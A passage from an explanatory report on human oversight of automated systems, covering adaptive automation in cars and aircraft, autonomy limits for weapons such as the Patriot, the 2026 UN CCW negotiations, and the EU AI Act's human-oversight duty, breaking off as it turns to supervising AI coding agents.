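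Comparing the two estimates requires a common scale, and nobody knows how to express the demands of wet roadworks, for example, as an amount of driver alertness. In practice, designers pick a threshold, but O'Hara and Higgins found very little research on how to choose one. When the car changes its level of autonomy, the driver's duties change too. Research on aircraft automation suggests that operators are poor at monitoring such changes and often do not know one has happened. The last step fails if the car accepts a sign of readiness, such as a hand on the wheel, from a driver who is not ready.

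A measurement that hovers around the threshold can make the system switch back and forth. Suppose the car takes over lane changes when a workload score rises above 60, and the score goes from 59 to 61, then 58, then 62. Control of lane changes would pass to the car, back to the driver and to the car again, perhaps within a minute. O'Hara and Higgins compare this to "chattering" alarms, which go on and off as a reading drifts across its limit. One remedy is to use two thresholds. If the car takes over above 60 but hands back only below 45, the same scores cause a single change. A minimum time between changes would also help, although the research does not show how long it should be. But both remedies make the system slower to correct a change it should not have made.

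A system can sometimes help the operator without changing who does what, which leaves less to misunderstand. It can postpone less urgent tasks, interrupt the operator less often or simplify the display.

### What can trigger a change

| Trigger | What the system uses | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | An alarm, or the end of a mapped road | Predictable | Takes no account of how this person is coping |
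| Performance | Missed tasks, slow responses, drifting in the lane | Close to what matters | The person has to do badly first |
| Gaze and posture | Direction of the eyes, closed eyelids, position of the head and hands | Works continuously without interrupting | People can look at something without noticing it |
| Brain and heart signals | Electrical activity of the brain (EEG), heart rate | May change before performance drops | Movement and surroundings affect them too |
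| Models of workload | A prediction from the tasks at hand | Can act in advance | A typical person may differ from this one |
| The person's command | A button or spoken request | No surprises | Adds a task when the person is busiest |

Many of these triggers can reveal a problem without showing whether to raise or lower the level of autonomy. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* describes a common finding that people perform best at a moderate workload and make more errors when bored or overloaded. A driver who drifts out of the lane may therefore need either more help or more to do. If the driver is bored and the car takes over more of the driving, it removes the little work that was keeping the driver awake. Pupil size is also ambiguous. *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index* cites an experiment with the video game Pong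 in which players' pupils widened most at moderate difficulty, so a narrower pupil could mean that the game was too easy or too hard.

Bodily signals can also change for reasons unrelated to the task. In *Multimodal Physiological Assessment of Contact-Rich Physical Human-Robot Interaction Under Varying Environmental Conditions* (2026), 12 people worked with a robot under 18 combinations of temperature, noise and light. Heat increased the bodily signs of workload, but the participants did the task equally well. An adaptive system that relied on those signs might have taken work away from people who were warm but still performing well. The paper itself concludes that measuring performance alone can miss strain, so researchers should measure both. That is sensible for studying workload, but strain alone does not show that someone needs the machine to take over.

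EEG detectors are fairly accurate in laboratories. *Workload analysis of pilot steep turn maneuvers using SR20 aircraft and EEG* lists earlier systems that identified pilots' workload or mental state correctly between 75% and 86% of the time, mostly in simulators. Even 86% may be too low for a system that acts by itself. Suppose a detector checks once a minute and is right 86% of the time, whether or not the pilot is overloaded. If the pilot is overloaded for 50 minutes out of 1,000, the detector catches 43 of them but also raises false alarms in 133 of the other 950. About three-quarters of the system's interventions would then come when the pilot doesn't need help.

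Requiring two positive readings in a row would reduce the false share to about a third if the errors were independent. But a cockpit that is too warm stays warm, so it may cause the same error in both readings. Combining different kinds of trigger should work better. For example, a car could wait until the driver had both looked away and drifted, although it would then miss drivers who did only one. O'Hara and Higgins found some support for combinations, but not enough research to recommend particular ones.

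Driver monitoring has the same limits. A camera can detect that a driver's eyes are closed or have left the road, and sensors can detect hands on the wheel. The driver in the San Antonio crash was looking at the infotainment display, which is the kind of inattention a camera can detect. But detection takes time, and if the system waits two seconds before flagging a glance as too long, a car traveling at 74 mph covers 66 meters. A camera is much less help with a driver who faces the road while thinking about something else, and it cannot show whether the driver knows what the car is doing. *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index* treats eye movements as a useful addition to people's own ratings and their performance, but says that the relationship between these measures is "not fully resolved".

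### Experiments on level and timing

David Kaber and Mica Endsley separated how much the machine does from how long it does it, two choices that designers tend to make together. In their 2004 paper, *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, participants controlled a changing situation while monitoring a second task. Automation at a low, intermediate or high level took over for 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, and participants worked manually for the rest. Other conditions were fully manual or fully automated.

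The level of automation mainly affected the main task. Participants performed best with low-level automation, while intermediate levels improved their awareness of the situation but did not improve performance or reduce workload. The timing of automation mainly affected how busy people felt and how well they did on the second task, which improved when automation was on for longer. The level that was best for performance did not work best at the longest duration, so a designer cannot choose the level and timing separately. The changes followed a fixed schedule, so the experiment tested the effects of varying automation but not whether a machine can tell when someone needs it.

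Wilson and Russell (2007) tested that in *Performance Enhancement in an Uninhabited Air Vehicle Task Using Psychophysiologically Determined Adaptive Aiding*. While people operated a simulated uncrewed aircraft, a neural network estimated from their bodily signals whether their mental workload was high or low, and high workload triggered help. People performed better with this help than with no help or with help at random moments. The random condition is important because any help might improve performance, regardless of timing. Performance improved more when the researchers based the trigger on each person's own limits instead of the group's average.

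Automation that sometimes returns work to people can also keep them alert to its failures. O'Hara and Higgins describe a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy in which nonprofessionals in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel while automation monitored the engines. Some of them periodically had to monitor the engines themselves, and afterward they were about 66% better at noticing when the automation failed. This supports the idea that varying the level of automation can slow the loss of awareness, but O'Hara and Higgins found no other direct test of how adaptive automation affects the handling of failures.

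Recent results are less encouraging. *Prototyping and Evaluating a Real-time Neuro-Adaptive Virtual Reality Flight Training System* (Van Weelden, Prinsen and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 Dutch air force pilots. The system adjusted the difficulty of training rather than the autonomy of a machine, but relied on the same kind of estimate. It recorded a pilot's EEG during a two-minute virtual flight, classified the workload as high or low, and made the next flight easier or harder. Flights ranged from clear weather to heavy fog with a false horizon. Each pilot also flew a fixed sequence that went from easy to hard.

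The researchers found no significant difference in flight performance, workload, engagement or simulator sickness. The group was small, and five short flights leave little time for a benefit to appear. The classifier may also have made too many mistakes. It had been right 78% of the time on data from six other pilots. If its errors were independent, it would get four adjustments in a row right for only about 37% of pilots. The pilots said they preferred the adaptive version, but only after the researchers had told them which version was adaptive.

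*Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) reports mixed results for two-handed remote control. People whose assistance adapted to signs of their emotional state had fewer negative feelings during the first task than another assisted group, but their average mental workload was no lower in either task (6.20 versus 5.90 in the first, 8.00 versus 7.90 in the second). Reducing frustration may be worthwhile in itself, but it does not necessarily leave people with more capacity to deal with an emergency.

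O'Hara and Higgins concluded that adaptive automation generally improves performance, with exceptions that the research could not explain. Workload tended to be lower than in manual work but higher than with automation at a fixed level, since people have to keep up with the changes. Most of the studies used simplified desktop tasks and participants with little training. The evidence that well-timed help can work is fairly good, but there is much less reason to think it would do better than a well-chosen fixed level for professionals in a real control room.

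### Who changes the level

Johnson (2025) calls who may change the division of work, and when, a central design choice. Operators generally prefer to decide for themselves. They have information that the machine lacks, such as that a pump is about to come back from maintenance, and a change they asked for does not surprise them. But operators most need help when they are too busy to ask for it, and they sometimes decide that asking is not worth the effort.

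If the system adjusts its own autonomy, the operator doesn't have to request changes but may have to work out what has just changed. An unexpected change can interrupt the task it was meant to ease and may reduce performance for a while.

Many designers combine the two, so that the person normally chooses and the machine acts when the person fails to. O'Hara and Higgins, following Inagaki and Sheridan, distinguish a person who does not respond when a response is necessary from one who responds wrongly. When a driver fails to brake, the car can brake without preventing anything the driver is trying to do. Blocking a wrong action is riskier, because the machine has to be right about the situation while the person is actively disagreeing with it. On the 737 MAX, for example, MCAS opposed the pilots because of false readings from a broken sensor.

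### The HAVEit handover

HAVEit, the European automated-car project mentioned earlier, took particular care with the last of the five steps. Its engineers wanted to prevent a car from silently giving up control and leaving nobody driving. They used *interlocked transitions*, in which the driver or the car can give up control only with clear information that the other has taken it.

When the car predicted that it would reach the limits of its ability, it alerted the driver. It then kept driving until it detected a sign that the driver had taken over, which could be holding the wheel, pushing on the wheel or a pedal, or pressing a button for a lower level of automation. If the driver ignored a series of increasingly urgent alarms, the car moved to a higher level of automation, brought itself to a safe stop and stayed there until the driver took over. UN Regulation 157 now requires a similar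 fallback.

The scheme is robust because the car parks itself if the driver does nothing. It works less well if the driver grabs the wheel without understanding the situation. The car could reduce this risk by handing over control in stages, for example by returning the steering while still controlling the distance to the car in front. Engineers would still have to decide what counts as evidence that the driver is ready for the next stage.

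HAVEit's car also started a handover to the driver when it detected that they were drowsy or distracted. This gives more of the driving to someone who has just become less able to do it, but the designers chose it because the driver remained responsible, and drivers in the tests understood and accepted these handovers. Having to steer may also wake a drowsy driver. But a driver who is seriously short of sleep needs rest, and a car that can stop safely would do better to suggest stopping. Whether a drowsy driver should be given more or less of the driving therefore depends on how tired they are and whether the car can manage without them.

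### Air France 447

Automation often hands back control because something has failed, and the failure may also leave people less able to take over. The crash of Air France flight 447 is the best-documented example. The 2012 final report by the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, describes the events almost second by second.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
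|---|---|
| 0 s | The pilot flying announced, "I have the controls", and pulled the nose up |
| 11 s | The other pilot said they had lost the speed readings |
| About 31 s | The left speed display had recovered |
| 46 s | A continuous stall warning began |
| About 1 min | All the speed displays had recovered |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returned |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hit the sea |

The original fault, ice in the speed sensors, had therefore nearly cleared by the time the aircraft stalled. The pilots probably never understood that they had lost only their speed readings. The computers had detected that the readings disagreed, but the crew received no message about it. The cockpit displays showed the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, and changed so quickly that reading them took attention away from flying.

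Some of the remaining automation made the situation more confusing. The flight director, a pair of bars that guide the pilot, disappeared and came back several times, and at one point indicated that the nose should go up. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. It then stopped because the measured speed had fallen so low that the computers rejected the data behind the warning. When the pilot later pushed the nose down, which was correct, the data became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by pulling up, which stopped the warning.

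By HAVEit's standard, this handover succeeded. The pilot put a hand on the control stick and said aloud that he was flying. This confirmed that someone had taken control, but the aircraft had no way to check whether he understood the problem. The copilots had never practiced flying by hand at high altitude or dealing with unreliable speed readings there. They had practiced responding to stall warnings at low altitude, in exercises where they knew the warning was coming. According to the BEA, the safety model assumed that any crew could first steady the aircraft and then diagnose the fault. Surprise prevented this crew from steadying the aircraft, which made it impossible for them to diagnose the fault.

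In the terms of the control-distribution diagram, no division of control was workable at that moment. An aircraft can't stop as a car can, but it can give the crew more time. The BEA notes that the flight controls would have kept the aircraft practically level if the pilot had not moved the nose, although turbulence made it roll and the engines were producing too little power to hold its speed indefinitely. A temporary mode that kept the wings level and held a safe combination of nose angle and engine power might have carried the aircraft through the minute without reliable speeds. Such a mode would have to work without the failed sensors and would need extensive testing, since a mistake in it could also cause an accident. It would also have to display the cause of the problem, or the crew would face the same surprise a minute later.

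The crash also points to a weakness in state-based triggers. The flight was fairly quiet until the autopilot disconnected, so a system measuring the pilots' workload would probably have detected nothing alarming. The handover itself reduced their ability to keep control. Before handing over, a machine would need to predict how well the person will cope with the next task, but how they are coping with the present task is a poor guide to that.

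### Variable autonomy and meaningful control

In *Let Me Take Over*, Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021) argue that *variable autonomy*, which lets people take or give up control of some or all of a system, is a way to ensure meaningful human control as well as to manage workload. Like earlier writers on the subject, they hold that a person's mere presence is not enough for such control.

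They argue that transferring control requires designers to specify who can transfer which task to whom, under what conditions, and why. Whoever receives the task also has to see what has happened so far. Once designers have settled this for everyone involved, including developers and managers, investigators can trace a decision to a particular person, and that person has the information to explain it. Designers who build in variable autonomy therefore have to provide much of what the tracing condition requires.

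Methnani and colleagues apply this to the Apple Card, a credit card that used a lending system supplied by Goldman Sachs. Some applicants complained that men had received much higher credit limits than their wives. Apple's staff could tell them only that an algorithm had decided. New York's financial regulator found no unlawful discrimination but criticized the lack of transparency and the poor response to complaints. Methnani and colleagues argue that with variable autonomy, a designated employee could have taken over a contested decision, examined it and changed it.

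The argument shows that good variable autonomy requires clear responsibilities, but a system with fixed autonomy can have them too. Apple could have appointed someone to explain and correct the lending system's decisions without varying its level of autonomy. Varying the level can even make responsibility harder to trace. If a car and its driver exchange control several times in a minute, an investigator needs a precise record of who had control at each moment, and the driver's honest recollection may differ from it. The lending example also leaves out time pressure, since an employee can spend a day on a disputed credit limit but a pilot must respond to a stall warning immediately.

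Methnani and colleagues offer no experiment, but they acknowledge some of these difficulties. They write that a person may not respond to a request to take over, and that control should pass only to someone who is capable, available and authorized. This is close to the rule that authority should not exceed ability. Variable autonomy lets designers follow that rule as conditions change, but they still have to find out who is capable at the moment of the change.

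### Protecting people from their own lapses

Few people would object if a car stopped itself because its driver had fainted, but more would object if the evidence that the driver was unfit were weaker. A system that took control whenever a detector like the one in the EEG example judged someone unfit would mostly override people who were operating it competently. A reasonable approach is to match the strength of the intervention to the strength of the evidence. A warning or a slightly longer following distance barely inconveniences a fit driver, so a doubtful sign can justify it. Taking over the steering requires much better evidence, both that the driver is unfit and that the car can drive better.

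Letting the person take back control limits the harm from a false alarm, but an unfit person can take it back too. Designers could require a deliberate action, such as holding a button while gripping the wheel. This might stop a confused driver from overriding the car by stamping on a pedal, as happened in Katy. It would also delay an alert driver who has seen a danger the car has missed, which is the greater risk when the car's reliability is in doubt.

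Helping overloaded people has a less visible drawback. If a system takes over whenever the work becomes difficult, people practice only the easy parts. If a driver meets 100 difficult situations a year and the car takes over in the hardest 90, the driver handles only the ten easiest and may become overloaded sooner the next year. The car would then step in more often, and the driver would get even less practice. Each takeover would be a correct response to the driver's state at the time, but repeated takeovers would gradually make that state worse.

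When lives are at risk, it would be wrong to withhold help from an overloaded operator to preserve their future skill. Operators have to practice in calm conditions or in a simulator instead. Employers can also record each time the machine intervenes. If an operator gets more help every month in similar conditions, either the trigger has become too sensitive or the operator is losing skill. The employer should find out which before the machine fails and the operator has to take over completely.

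## Limiting autonomy in advance by design and by law

A system that adjusts its own autonomy has to keep estimating how well its operator is coping, and its estimates are often wrong. Operating limits set in advance make those estimates unnecessary. Designers, commanders or lawmakers decide where, when, against what and for which tasks a machine may act alone, and they try to make the limits narrow enough that people keep sufficient control. For example, UN vehicle rules limit the roads on which a car may drive itself while the driver looks away. The most detailed proposals concern weapons, which can kill the wrong people in seconds and often can't be called back.

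A loitering munition is a small drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. Suppose its software mistakes one model of civilian truck for a military vehicle, and such a truck appears on average 0.01 times per square kilometer per hour.

| Mission | Area | Duration | Civilian trucks it can expect to mistake for targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 4 km² | 30 minutes | 0.02 |
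| Wide | 100 km² | 6 hours | 6 |

A mission covering 100 square kilometers for six hours can be expected to produce 300 times as many mistakes as one covering four square kilometers for half an hour, even if the software is equally error-prone in both. The narrower limits also make the commander better able to keep control. Someone can study recent pictures of four square kilometers before the launch, and what they learn will probably still be true half an hour later. Nobody can study the larger area that closely or count on the pictures staying accurate for six hours.

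A limit on target types, such as "only radar transmitters", excludes most civilian objects from the start. A limit on the number of attacks reduces the harm if everyone's assumptions are wrong, since a vehicle with 20 missiles could otherwise make the same mistake 20 times.

A limit on autonomy works only as well as the mechanism that enforces it. If an enemy jams satellite navigation, a drone may leave its permitted area without detecting that it has. Designers therefore need to pair each limit with a safe response for when enforcement fails, such as making the drone disarm itself when it loses its position.

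### Rules that tie control to the mission

Each of the three weapons policies described earlier (boxed, supervised and denied autonomy) applies one kind of control to every weapon. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini object to this uniformity. They consider a policy like boxed autonomy, which they associate with the Dutch government, too permissive when a weapon searches for targets among civilians. But requiring close control of every weapon would be too strict for a gun that shoots down incoming rockets.

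They propose "if-then" rules instead. The "if" part describes the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it behaves. The "then" part sets the human control required, on a five-level scale adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

| Level | Who does what | Closest policy |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Denied autonomy |
| L2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them | Denied autonomy |
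| L3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve the attack | Denied autonomy |
| L4 | A program selects and attacks, and a person can stop it | Supervised autonomy |
| L5 | A program selects and attacks within goals set beforehand | Boxed autonomy |

L1 or L2 is the default, and states would have to agree internationally on any exception. L3 may be enough if planners have already identified the targets, or if a person has confirmed that no civilians are present. L4 may be enough for a weapon that defends a place or vehicle with people in it, but L5 is never acceptable. Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making make a weapon less predictable, so they always count in favor of more human control.

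The last rule seems too strict. Amoroso and Tamburrini relax control over planned targets because people have in effect already made the decision. The same reasoning could justify L5 for a weapon that spends ten minutes over an area of sea where a commander has just confirmed there are only enemy warships. A defender of the rule could reply that states would soon extend the exception to places nobody had checked.

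An invented example shows how such a rule might work. A warship detects eight missiles, 25 km away and flying at 900 meters per second. It has to fire before they come within 5 km, which leaves about 22 seconds. If an officer needs four seconds to approve each shot, the officer can approve five and the other three missiles get through. If the missiles fly at 300 meters per second, there are 67 seconds, and approving all eight takes only 32. The navy could therefore adopt this rule:

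- If an object is approaching the ship faster than 600 meters per second, the system may fire unless the officer stops it (L4).
- If the object is slower, the officer must approve the shot (L3).

An airliner flies at about 250 meters per second, which is slow enough that the system always needs the officer's approval to fire at one. The rule matches the system's autonomy to the officer's ability to control it, because it requires approval only when the officer has time to give it.

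When eight missiles approach at 900 meters per second, the officer has less than three seconds per missile to notice a mistake, so the veto adds little protection. The speed limit set in advance is what protects other aircraft, but that rule depends on the radar. If a fault makes a slow aircraft look fast, the system may fire at it, and the officer will probably not notice in time to stop it.

### What air defence crews could know and do

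Armed forces have used weapons of this kind for decades. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems, a type of weapon that at least 89 militaries operate. They concluded that human control had become meaningless in some situations because the systems worked too fast, and the tasks were too complex, for crews to think about what they were doing. They also concluded that human control had become less meaningful over the years as machines took over more tasks.

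One of their main cases is the Patriot, a US system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, the aircraft did not respond to the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft, probably because of a fault on board. The rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence.

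Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control, in addition to the power to call off an attack. The inquiry's findings show that this crew was far from meeting them.

| What a crew needs | What this crew had |
|---|---|
| An understanding of how the system picks targets, including its known weaknesses | Training on generic threats, with too little on false alarms |
| An understanding of the situation | A radar track, no reply from the aircraft and only an indirect link to headquarters |
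| The capacity to question what the machine reports | About one minute, while apparently under attack |

The inquiry also criticized an operating limit, the Patriot's criteria for recognizing anti-radiation missiles. These covered many types found around the world, when they could have covered only those Iraq was likely to have. Tighter criteria might have saved the Tornado even if the Patriot crew had been no faster or better informed.

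On April 2, 2003, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, reconstructed the event in *Army of None* (2018). After the Tornado's loss, crews kept their launchers on standby to prevent them from firing. When a track that looked like a ballistic missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" to prepare for an attack, but the system was in automatic mode and fired at once. There was no ballistic missile. The standby order was a sensible operating limit, but the officer removed it with a single order without foreseeing that the system would fire.

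The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. Such procedures suit a heavy missile attack, but in the 2003 Iraq war the coalition flew about 41,000 aircraft sorties, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would be wrong. A crew trained to expect mostly missiles would have no reason to suspect that so many warnings were false.

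People can also introduce errors. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's computer had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending toward them. A rule requiring a human decision would not have saved the aircraft, because humans made the decision to fire.

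Bode and Watts argue that control at the moment of use is decisive, and that states should write their three conditions into international law. They also fear that governments have quietly come to accept a minimal human role through decades of air defence. The four systems they studied closely had all been involved in failures. This was hard to avoid, but it means the cases cannot show how often crews stopped a wrong shot. The Tornado case also suggests that earlier control deserves more weight than they give it, because someone with months to prepare could have narrowed the system's targeting criteria, while a crew with one minute and a poor radio link may never meet their conditions.

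### The rules in December 2026

The main US rule is still Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 on "appropriate levels of human judgment", issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It does not require a person to approve each attack, and the word "appropriate" lets the level vary with the weapon and the situation. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intends. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. One exemption from review covers supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks. This is close to the L4 exception that Amoroso and Tamburrini accept.

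This directive may soon change. In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭晶晶, 2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua on a Washington Post investigation. By late September, the government had not published an update.

International talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Since any party can block a decision, a group of experts from its member states has spent years looking for wording that everyone can accept. A draft from December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To ensure it, states should:

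- limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out alone
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without a person
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable itself
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects

The draft also addressed the abilities of the people in charge, calling on states to test weapons in realistic simulations, train operators in what the weapons can and cannot do, provide understandable displays, and reduce automation bias as far as possible. These measures are sensible, but the draft used "should" rather than "must" for nearly all of them. It included no test of whether a trained operator could control the weapon.

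The group adopted its final report on September 4, 2026. According to 谭晶晶, US and Russian diplomats had several safeguards removed on the last day, in a closed session to which each country brought about ten lawyers. The removed safeguards included requirements that weapons work predictably and reliably and that states consider ethics. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays the same investigation, reports that the two countries also forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. This requirement would have been close to L3 control.

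At a preparatory meeting that month, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained that the agreed elements still require control and human judgment to ensure that states obey the law. They also require that people can understand a weapon's expected effects. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had deleted important paragraphs at the last minute, but it still wanted to use the text as a basis for a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reached a similar judgment. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that more than 70 states considered the group's draft elements good enough to start negotiating.

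The report also describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by the person operating it. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out a difficulty with this wording. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, as a launcher is with its missile. In a modern network, however, one sensor may find a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it, and whichever weapon is nearest may fire. The combination can change with every attack, so it may be impossible to determine in advance what the system consists of. This is a practical problem as well as a legal one, because a commander cannot test or confine a system whose parts are not yet known.

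The convention's 128 parties began meeting on November 16 to decide what to do with the text. Shortly before, Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) that 163 countries had voted for a United Nations resolution on the subject and that a Peruvian ambassador had proposed completing a draft protocol by 2028. At the conference, campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

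The conference did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty on AI weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written from a pro-treaty standpoint, describes how the wording weakened overnight. At about two in the morning on November 21, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 the proposal was only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no mention of prohibitions. The expert group will work on this in 2027 and 2028, and only then will states decide whether the result is to be binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants binding rules that preserve meaningful human control, regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear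 and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026).

The general laws of war apply to all weapons, including autonomous ones. They prohibit attacks on civilians and attacks that would cause civilians excessive harm, but they do not specify how much a human must do before a weapon fires.

### Whether the law should require human control

Amoroso and Tamburrini give three arguments for a legal requirement. The first is that machines cannot reliably distinguish soldiers from civilians or weigh military gain against civilian harm. Systems that learn from examples can make strange mistakes that a person would easily spot. The second is that there may be nobody criminally responsible for an unlawful attack if commanders and engineers can all plead that they did not foresee it. The third is that human dignity requires a human to decide whether to kill a person.

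These arguments do not all support the same rule. The first depends on facts that could change, since a machine might become better than a frightened soldier at recognizing civilians. It also assumes that the person has time to spot the mistake. The second can backfire if the law requires someone to approve each attack at machine speed, because that person may take the blame for decisions they had no real chance to assess. The argument from dignity does not depend on accuracy. It is strongest against weapons that target people and hardly applies to a gun that shoots down rockets. This fits the position of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups that JURIST describes as seeking to prohibit autonomous weapons aimed at people.

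Some states oppose new rules. According to the United Nations transcript of the September meeting, Russia argued that existing law is enough, that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. The US prefers voluntary norms. The best argument against new rules is the need to defend against fast attacks. The warship in the example would take three hits if every shot needed approval, and the people on board have a claim to protection too. A state may also fear that it will obey a requirement while its enemies do not. An approval step can be a software setting, so an inspector examining a drone cannot easily tell whether its owner will leave that setting on in a war.

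The speed of some attacks justifies an exception for defensive weapons, which Amoroso and Tamburrini already allow. It is a much weaker justification for a drone that searches a town for people, because there is usually time for a human to decide, even if the delay may mean missing a military opportunity. The fear of cheating is harder to answer. Amoroso and Tamburrini want a treaty to include transparency and verification, but verifying what software did during a battle would require records that armies would be reluctant to share.

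Claims that autonomous weapons have already killed people should be treated with caution. The best-known case is from Libya in 2020. A United Nations panel of experts reported in 2021 that drones and autonomous weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2 had "hunted down" retreating troops and convoys, and that these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any drone had been choosing its own targets at the time, or that anyone had died in such an attack, although news reports presented the case as the first killing by an autonomous drone. The head of the Kargu-2's manufacturer, who had an interest in denying the claim, said the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button.

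In November 2026 the director of Stop Killer Robots made a broader claim, quoted by Løvold, that armies were deploying autonomous weapons technology, "including AI in the targeting cycle". That phrase also covers software that only suggests targets to a person. Such software can be dangerous if the person approves every suggestion, but it is at L2 or L3, so a ban on L5 would not affect it.

### The EU's duty of human oversight

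The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, also addresses human oversight, though it does not apply to systems used only for military purposes. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI, which includes systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and safety components in products such as medical devices. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Article 14 is a kind of matching rule because it requires oversight in proportion to a system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

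The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect when it is not working properly
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or not use the system at all
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Article 26 also requires the organization using the system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. When a system identifies people from a distance by their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law may waive this confirmation requirement for police, border and asylum authorities if it would be disproportionate.

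These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed earlier that year to postpone them. They now apply from December 2, 2027, to uses such as hiring and lending, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Nobody can yet say how well Article 14 works in practice.

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, doubts that such laws can work. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies and compared what they required of overseers with research on what people can do. People often follow bad advice from algorithms, and when they overrule an algorithm, they frequently make the result worse. Green argues that the policies therefore do harm as well as failing to help. They make it acceptable for a government to use a flawed algorithm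 because a human is supposedly checking it, and they shift the blame for its errors from the agency and the manufacturer to that human.

An employer could satisfy the wording of the legal duty to remain aware of overreliance with a warning on a training slide, and still have overseers who approve nearly everything. In the experiment on decision aids described earlier, trainees who had only heard that the aid could fail checked it less thoroughly than those who had seen it fail. The employer could also easily prove that a stop button exists, but it would be harder to show that anyone would know when to press it.

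In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price also criticize lawmakers for often requiring a human without deciding what that human is for. Someone who is supposed to catch errors needs expertise and time, while someone who listens to rejected applicants needs patience and the power to reopen their cases. If the law does not choose between these roles, the person may be equipped for neither.

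Article 14 is arguably more careful than many of the policies Green surveyed, because it places most of the burden on the provider and requires that people can oversee the system "effectively". Much of the objection would disappear if regulators took that word to mean that providers must test real overseers on realistic failures, but it would still apply if they accepted a list of design features.

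Green would require a government agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. Both claims would then go to public review. An agency that could not show that its overseers catch errors would have to find another safeguard or do without the algorithm. This requirement is demanding and could delay systems that would help people even with imperfect oversight. A reasonable compromise would be to require such evidence first where mistakes are serious and hard to reverse.

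Governments are still adding commitments of this kind. On November 30, 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. These checks could answer part of Green's objection if they examined the overseers as well as the AI systems.

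## AI agents and the people who supervise them

For many AI agents, the human overseer is whoever gave the agent its task. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair the checkout page of an online shop. The agent's large language model chooses each step and carries it out with tools such as a file reader, a web search or a command line. The agent reads the shop's code, makes a plan, changes six files and runs the tests. One test fails, so it installs another software package and tries again. It may stop to ask for permission, and at the end it presents the finished change with a summary.

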